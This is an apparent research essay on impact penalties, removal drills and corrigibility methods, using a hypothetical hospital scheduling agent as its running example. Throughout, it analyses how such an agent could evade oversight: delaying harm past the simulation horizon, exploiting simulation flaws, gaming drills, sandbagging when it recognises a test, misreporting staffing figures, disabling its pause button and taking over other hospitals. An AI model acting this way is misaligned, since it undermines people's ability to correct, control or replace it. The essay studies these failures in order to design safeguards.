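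A commenter on *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* warned that a step-by-step comparison can miss delayed harm, which gives an agent an incentive to act through long chains of events that nobody can model well. Turner replied that his version runs both simulations indefinitely, but agreed that modelling such chains is a lot to ask.

The flaw also affects removal cost. Designers can reduce it by drawing the length of each simulation at random, so that the agent has no fixed date past which it can delay damage to avoid the penalty. This has much the same effect as gradually discounting later months, so delay still lowers the penalty but never removes it. With the earlier monthly discount factor of 0.98, damage that begins only after five years keeps 30% of its weight.

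With a stepwise baseline, longer forecasts also leave the agent no reason to repair the damage, as in the earlier example of the open front door. The theatre agent is penalized for the shortage when it cancels the training course. Six months later there may still be time to run the course, but reinstating it would not reverse any of that penalty.

The never-deployed baseline with refunds rewards the agent for reinstating the course and penalizes it for the shortage whenever the shortage occurs. But this works only while the agent is in service. If the hospital expects to replace the agent after three years, the agent receives no penalty for a shortage in the fourth year unless the simulation extends that far.

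### Checks and their limits

The removal drill is the most direct check for backups and helpers. The hospital switches off one copy of the agent, then all the copies and the programs they wrote. In Way A, the theatres keep running at an annual rate of 162 after the first step but fall to 40 after the second, so staff can see that the figure for a single copy was misleading.

Staff can only switch off the programs they know about. If they miss a helper program, the operating theatres run smoothly and the hospital appears to have passed, so someone should log which programs change the lists during the drill. The agent also must not know the date of the drill, or it could leave the planners an unusually easy week. Comparing the lists it leaves before drills with those it leaves before ordinary weeks would reveal this, but only after several drills. One hospital's drill is also weak evidence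 of what would happen if fifty hospitals lost their agents on the same evening.

Comparing the simulation's forecast with the result of each drill can also show whether the agent is exploiting the simulation. An agent that optimizes against an imperfect simulation tends to choose actions whose harm the simulation underestimates. For example, it might leave the planners a 600-page manual. Simulated planners who remember every page manage a rate of 90, while the real ones get lost within days. The critic of non-obstruction similarly argued that if a measure assumes people will act competently, an AI can leave them in a position where any mistake is disastrous.

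The most informative comparison is between routines the agent designed and routines people designed. Suppose the simulation predicts a rate of 90 for both, but drills measure 85 with people's routines and 50 with the agent's. The simulation then overestimates the rate by 5 units for people's routines and by 40 for the agent's, a difference of 35. If weekly scores have a standard deviation of 25, as in the earlier example, two drill weeks for each kind of routine give this difference a standard error of 25 units, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Eight weeks for each reduce the standard error to 12.5. This check also cannot detect damage that would appear only years later.

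To look for withheld effort, designers can train another version of the agent with a penalty weight of zero and have both versions schedule the same past weeks. Some loss of service is expected, since moving from Way A to Way B reduces service by 2 units and raises the fallback level by 30. A loss of service that does not raise the fallback level, such as the 15 units patients lose when they learn their dates late, is a warning sign. Training results vary by chance, so designers would need several versions of each kind. An agent that recognises the replay as a test may make a full effort there and hold back in the real hospital. A replay also won't reveal a misleading report to managers, but an auditor can check the agent's staffing figures against the payroll.

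One proposed test gives an agent a strong incentive to exploit flaws in an impact measure. Researchers build an agent that maximizes only its reward over the next few steps. It receives its reward $r$ if its measured impact $i$ is below 1, and nothing otherwise. Ordinary tasks earn at most 1 point, but one act, blowing up the moon in the original example, earns a huge reward, $R$, and should be impossible without a large impact.

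If the measure works, the agent ignores the prize. If the measure has a loophole, a plan with probability $p$ of collecting the prize undetected has an expected reward of $pR$, so the agent tries it once $p$ exceeds $1/R$. With a prize of 1,000 points, it will try a plan with just over a 0.1% chance of success. Its first attempt will probably fail, so the researchers learn about the loophole while the agent is still bad at using it. However, a far-sighted agent might wait for a better plan. The test also assumes that the agent's chance of success does not jump from one in a million to 90%.

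For removal cost, researchers could run the test in a simulated hospital, replace $i$ with measured fallback damage, and offer the prize for running every theatre with no planner able to take over. They would need to keep the strict cut-off, because an ordinary subtracted penalty would let the agent accept 30 units of measured damage in exchange for 1,000 points. That choice wouldn't show whether the measure is flawed. An agent that collects the prize while its measured damage stays below 1 has found a flaw in the measure, perhaps one involving a backup or a hidden program.

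If an agent leaves the prize alone, that is weaker evidence, because the agent may not have been clever enough to find the loophole. The agent also looks only a few steps ahead, so it gains nothing from slow methods such as cancelling a training course, which a far-sighted theatre agent could still use.

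## Hard limits, fixed priorities and handover plans instead of a penalty

An agent penalized for raising its removal cost will still raise it whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. At a penalty weight of 1 on fallback damage, the theatre agent would take over the neighbouring hospitals' theatres, because it would gain 300 units and incur a penalty of 100. Designers who find that unacceptable could set a limit that no gain can override, rank safety above the task, require a plan for handing the work back, or give the agent a different goal.

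### A floor under the fallback level

Carey and Everitt's algorithm picks the policy with the highest expected task reward, $R$, among those that meet three constraints:

$$\max_{\pi} E^{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1, \quad P^{\pi}(C=0)=1, \quad E^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$$

$C$ is 0 when the human is vigilant, so the constraints are obedience, vigilance and caution. If at least one policy meets all three, the algorithm returns one, and people can expect to end up at or above the neutral level. This holds even if the designers chose a poor task reward $R$, because $R$ only ranks policies that meet the constraints. But the designers need correct figures for all three constraints under every policy the agent might choose, including people's true utility after shutdown.

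At the hospital, caution means setting a minimum, or floor, for the fallback level. The table compares floors of 100 and 90 with a penalty on fallback damage at λ = 1. In the limited role, described earlier, the agent runs only a third of the theatres, which gains 21 units and leaves the fallback level at 90. The takeover lowers the fallback level to 0.

| Options available | Penalty, λ = 1 | Floor at 100 | Floor at 90 |
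|---|---|---|---|
| Ways A, B, C and D | B | B | B |
| The four ways and the takeover | Takeover | B | B |
| Ways A and D | A | D | D |
| Ways A and D and the limited role | A | D | Limited role |

With either floor, the agent rejects the takeover no matter how much it would gain. If Way A is the only useful option, the agent does nothing. A floor also makes compromises easier to reach. With a floor at 90, the agent chooses the limited role even if that role's gain is 20 instead of 21, whereas with the penalty it chooses that role only within a narrow range of weights or not at all.

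However, a floor gives the agent no reason to keep the fallback level above it. In Way C the fallback level is 115, so with a floor at 100 the agent could build the tools and then let the planners lose 15 units' worth of practice. Designers could combine a floor at 90 with a penalty weight of 1 on any damage above it. The agent would then choose Way B if it exists and the limited role otherwise.

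Estimation errors matter more near a floor. If the simulation has a standard error of 1 unit, Way B, at exactly 100, will appear to breach a floor of 100 about half the time, so the designers would have to set the floor a few units lower. The caution condition is an average, so the agent could meet it despite a disastrous winter unless the designers set a separate floor for each month.

Carey and Everitt's guarantee doesn't cover cases where no policy meets the constraints. A hospital already in Way A has a fallback level of 70, and nothing the agent does this month can raise it to 100. One solution is a floor that starts at 70 and rises by about 3.3 units a month, reaching 100 after the nine months the planners need to relearn the job.

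### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi gives each safety property a score of its own and ranks all of them above the task. In his version of the off-switch game, the agent can propose an action and wait for approval, act at once and disable the switch, or shut itself down. It can also send the human a message. Five scores, in order of priority, make up its objective:

1. Deference is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts at once or shuts itself down.
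2. Switch access falls below zero if the agent changes the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact falls below zero if the agent changes a set of auxiliary scores.
5. Task reward lies between $-B$ and $B$.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these scores, with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \alpha_3 > \alpha_4 > \alpha_5 > 0$. This order alone doesn't protect safety, because a large task reward could still outweigh a small impact. Nayebi therefore requires minimum gaps between the weights:

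$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

An agent that acts without approval drops from +1 to −1 on deference and loses $2\alpha_1$. The first condition makes this loss larger than the most the agent could gain in return, which is $2\alpha_3$ in truthfulness plus $\alpha_4$ in low impact plus $2B\alpha_5$ in task reward. In the third condition, $|c_{\min}|$ acts as the smallest impact that the ranking has to protect against.

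Suppose the task reward ranges from −100 to 100 and the smallest such impact is 0.1. Weights of 3,400, 3,000, 2,200, 2,100 and 1 meet all three conditions. An impact of 0.1 then lowers the agent's score by 210 points, while the largest possible improvement in task reward raises it by 200. Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, preserves access to the switch, tells the truth, has no measured impact and, within those limits, does the task as well as it can.

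#### What the impact term tracks

Agents often cannot observe the whole situation, so Nayebi adapts attainable utility preservation to work with beliefs, meaning the probabilities the agent assigns to possible situations:

$$\text{BeliefAUP} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|E_{s \sim b_{\varnothing}}[u_i(s)] - E_{s \sim b'}[u_i(s)]\Big|$$

Each of the $k$ auxiliary scores $u_i$ rates a situation from 0 to 1. The belief $b'$ describes the next situation if the agent acts, and $b_{\varnothing}$ describes it if the agent does nothing at this step. If doing nothing leaves the agent 95% sure that the switch will work, and acting leaves it only 80% sure, the score for a working switch differs by 0.15.

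Nayebi's suggested scores include whether the switch works, whether someone could switch the agent off within a set number of steps, and whether the agent's own values are unchanged. These scores stay the same when the theatre agent moves from Way B to Way A, because the manager can still reach a working switch and no score covers the planners' practice.

Designers could add the fallback level as a fifth score, divided by 100 and capped at 1. If the planners would otherwise build the lists, a month of Way A lowers this score by 0.01 and changes the average over five scores by 0.002. With the weights above, the agent loses 4.2 points, which is enough to make it prefer Way B, since Way B earns only 0.17 points a month less than Way A. But if Way A is the only useful option, it earns 5.2 points a month, so the agent accepts the impact. The weight gaps protect only against impacts of 0.1 or more,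 and the planners' gradual loss of practice has a far smaller impact each month.

Nayebi offers two remedies for very small impacts, with opposite effects at the hospital. One rounds every impact up to the next multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.1, the penalty for a month of Way A would be 210 points, and the agent would stop. The other ignores impacts below a margin, so the agent could wear down the planners' skill without penalty. Rounding up protects better against slow damage, but the agent would refuse almost any action whose estimated impact is not exactly zero.

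#### Whether the framework limits removal cost

Nayebi proves that an agent can meet his criteria for accepting correction and still leave people worse off in expectation. To show that his own agent benefits people, he assumes that the human is vigilant and that the game satisfies caution "by design". In the single-round game, caution means that immediate shutdown has an expected value of at least zero in the starting situation. Chance determines that situation, so the agent's behaviour cannot make the assumption false.

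The version with many rounds comes closer to limiting removal cost. It adds a *control meter* that rises from 0 to 1 as people lose control. Every action except shutdown raises the meter by an amount the designers assign to that action, plus or minus some noise. The agent must not raise the meter's expected value more than doing nothing would. Designers can also multiply the value of shutdown by one minus the meter reading, so a reading of 0.3 would reduce a fallback level of 100 to 70, as in Way A.

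But the meter covers lost practice only if the designers have rated list-building as risky. The theorem's bound is also weak. If the agent commits no safety violation, the probability that the meter ever exceeds a reading $m$ in $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-m^2/(2T)}$. For a reading of 0.5 over 24 monthly rounds, the bound is 99.5%.

The theorem on human benefit compares people's total utility with what they would get from shutdown on the first day, and it assumes caution only for that day. At the hospital, the assumption holds on the first day, when the fallback level is 100, but it doesn't cover the level two years later. If someone removed the agent during the period studied, the total would include the damage. But the theorem guarantees a benefit only if the expected task utility is at least $B$ even in the worst situation without a safety violation. If this condition applies to each round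 separately, people must get the maximum in every round, because $B$ is also the most that one round can yield.

Nayebi's framework therefore assumes a low removal cost. Designers could help limit that cost by adding people's fallback level to the framework's impact term, but they would face the same measurement and baseline problems as with a penalty.

### Handing the work back

Switching an agent off does not necessarily stop what it has started. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, imagines an AI that paints a car pink by building tiny machines that copy themselves. A shutdown button suspends the AI but may leave the machines running. In an *abortable* plan, the AI builds the machines so that an abort instruction at any stage makes them and all their copies destroy themselves. The half-finished plan and the abort together then have very little effect on the world.

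If the manager switches off the theatre agent, it makes no more changes to the lists. But patients' operation dates for the next six weeks still depend on its constant repairs, and programs it wrote may still be running. To make its work abortable, the agent would have to keep current records, readable by the planners, of which operations can move and which cannot. It would also have to leave the planners enough lists to schedule themselves that they stay in practice. The hospital would then need a wind-down procedure that staff have tested.

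A handover should keep whatever the planners can operate themselves. In Way C, returning everything to its earlier state would delete the agent's tools and lower the fallback level from 115 to 100.

Keeping a project abortable can take more resources than a penalty would justify. In the earlier example of a hospital moving to a new records system, removing the agent during the four risky months would lower the next year's fallback level by 40 units. Suppose the hospital could give up 3 units to run the old system in parallel, which would reduce that damage to 5. With a 1.25% chance of removal each month, the expected damage would fall from 2 units to 0.25. An agent penalized only for expected damage would not give up 3 units to prevent 1.75 units of it, but a floor of 95 on the fallback level would require the parallel system. The floor seems better here, because without the parallel system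 managers might tolerate a faulty agent until the move was over.

A wind-down may also rely on the agent's cooperation, and managers may not want that if they have caught it doing harm. The hospital therefore needs one procedure that uses the agent's help and another that works without it.

When the agent does help, people should decide how much winding down to allow. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training language models with the single goal of helping designated people guide and correct them. In one example, an agent is painting a car when its owner tells it to shut down. It asks whether to stop immediately or put the paint away first, and the owner lets it clean up. The theatre agent could similarly ask whether to finish Monday's list. The manager should set a time limit, since an agent could otherwise delay its removal by finding more to tidy up.

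A handover plan guarantees little by itself. After two years without incident, the hospital may cut the time for rehearsing it, and the agent has no reason to object unless a floor or a penalty gives it one.

### Goals based on people's own power

Designers could also make people's abilities the agent's main goal. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent that tries to increase people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, without guessing which goals they actually have. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, refine the measure. For a person $h$ in situation $s$, it is

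$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

$C_h^{g}(s)$ is the probability that the person reaches goal $g$, discounted for delay, and $\zeta$ is a number above 1 that gives more weight to reliable success. With $\zeta = 2$, someone who can reach any of eight goals immediately and with certainty has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of power. If each attempt succeeds half the time, the squared probabilities add up to $8 \times 0.25 = 2$, and the person has 1 bit. The agent favours actions that raise people's power over the long run, with extra weight for the people who have the least power.

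In a small experiment in the 2025 paper, a locked door separated a simulated person from part of a gridworld. In all five training runs, the agent learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. The person can still use the unlocked door when the agent is gone, so this help doesn't make them dependent on the agent.

Scheduling is different, because people's measured power includes the help they get from a running agent. Heitzig and Potham examine an agent that can disable a pause button and a destroy button. A person has $y$ bits of power with the agent active and $x$ bits without it, and each working button adds one bit because it gives the person another choice. For most settings, the agent disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to use either button or the gap $y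 - x$ is too large.

When $x$ and $y$ are large, leaving only the pause button on is better for the agent's objective than disabling both if

$$p\,\gamma\,(y-x) < 1,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the person presses pause at each step and $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a gap of 10 bits, the agent leaves the button on if $p$ is below about 10%. With a gap of 20 bits, the limit falls to about 5%.

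The gap is how much power people would lose if the agent were removed. The more they rely on the agent, the stronger its reason to disable its pause button, whether the gap comes from the agent's good service or people's lost skills. This goal could therefore make the original problem worse.

Both papers acknowledge that reducing dependence requires another change. The 2026 paper suggests having the agent plan as if it might stop working at any step, temporarily or permanently. This is close to the simulated removal in the penalty, and even a small assumed chance of removal would make Way B better than Way A. The change should also reduce the gap, which would weaken the agent's reason to disable the button. But the hospital would still lose 60 units by removing the agent in Way B, so the button would need separate protection. Heitzig and Potham do not test the suggestion.

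A hard limit could also be based on power. The agent could help whoever it works for, as long as it expects people's long-term power to be at least what it would be if today's level continued. The limit depends on people's current power, so if that had already fallen, the agent would only have to maintain the lower level.

### Language-model agents

Most of these methods assume that designers can calculate the consequences of each action, but a language-model agent usually has no explicit model of the world that they could use to do so. Training adjusts a neural network to earn more reward over many *episodes*, or complete attempts at a task. Nayebi says his framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models, because developers would still need ways to learn the separate scores.

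Errors in learned scores could overturn the ranking. With the weights in the earlier example, an impact of 0.1 outweighs the best possible task gain by only 10 points, while an error of 0.01 in the deference score shifts the total by 34 points. Developers can avoid this particular error by checking a log to see whether the agent waited for approval, but they can't use a log to check how well the planners would manage alone.

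Developers could estimate that by ending training episodes with a simulated removal. The agent would run a simulated theatre department until a random week, when the simulation would shut down the agent and every program it had written. As in a real drill, the date has to be random so that the agent cannot prepare for it. Stand-in planners would then run the theatres using the records the agent had left. The agent's reward would be its service score minus λ times any amount by which the stand-ins fell short of the never-deployed level.

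The stand-ins must also lose skill without practice, as real planners do. If another language model plays the planners, it will be as capable after two idle years as before, and the agent may learn that Way A is harmless. Developers could make the stand-ins' skill depend on how many lists the agent has let them build, and use removal drills to estimate how quickly that skill fades. Two years of scheduling may not fit in one episode, so some episodes could begin in a department that has already used the agent for eighteen months.

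Written examples are another way to train such agents. Potham and Harms propose training models on short stories labelled by whether the agent behaved correctly, along with reinforcement learning in which people or other models score the behaviour. They also propose testing whether the behaviour lasts as models grow from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. These are research plans without results.

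One of their stories resembles the theatre example. An agent told to reduce waiting times at a clinic finds that the efficient schedule is hard on elderly patients, so it gives them more time on its own initiative. This is labelled wrong because the agent should have followed its instructions. In another story, an agent installs a new algorithm for factory robots as instructed, reports that product defects will rise and is ready to restore the old one. This is labelled correct.

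A theatre agent trained on such stories would probably tell managers that the planners were losing practice and leave the decision to them. This keeps people in charge, but it prevents dependence only if the managers act on the warning.

Hospitals could also hand the work back in stages. In a six-week handover, the agent might draft the lists for two weeks while the planners correct them. The planners would then draft the lists for two weeks while the agent checks them, and work alone for the last two weeks. A language-model agent changes the lists through software tools, so staff can enforce each stage by withdrawing the agent's permissions. A sharp fall in performance at one stage would show which part of the job the planners could no longer do. Developers could include the same stages in training and reward the agent for how well the planners perform at the end.

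A developer's published rules for its models could address reliance too, but a rule about individual users might not help the hospital. Each manager who asks for Monday's list gets what they wanted, and the dependence builds up over hundreds of requests. The rule would need to cover the whole organisation. For example, it could require the agent to report every three months how many lists the planners had built themselves.
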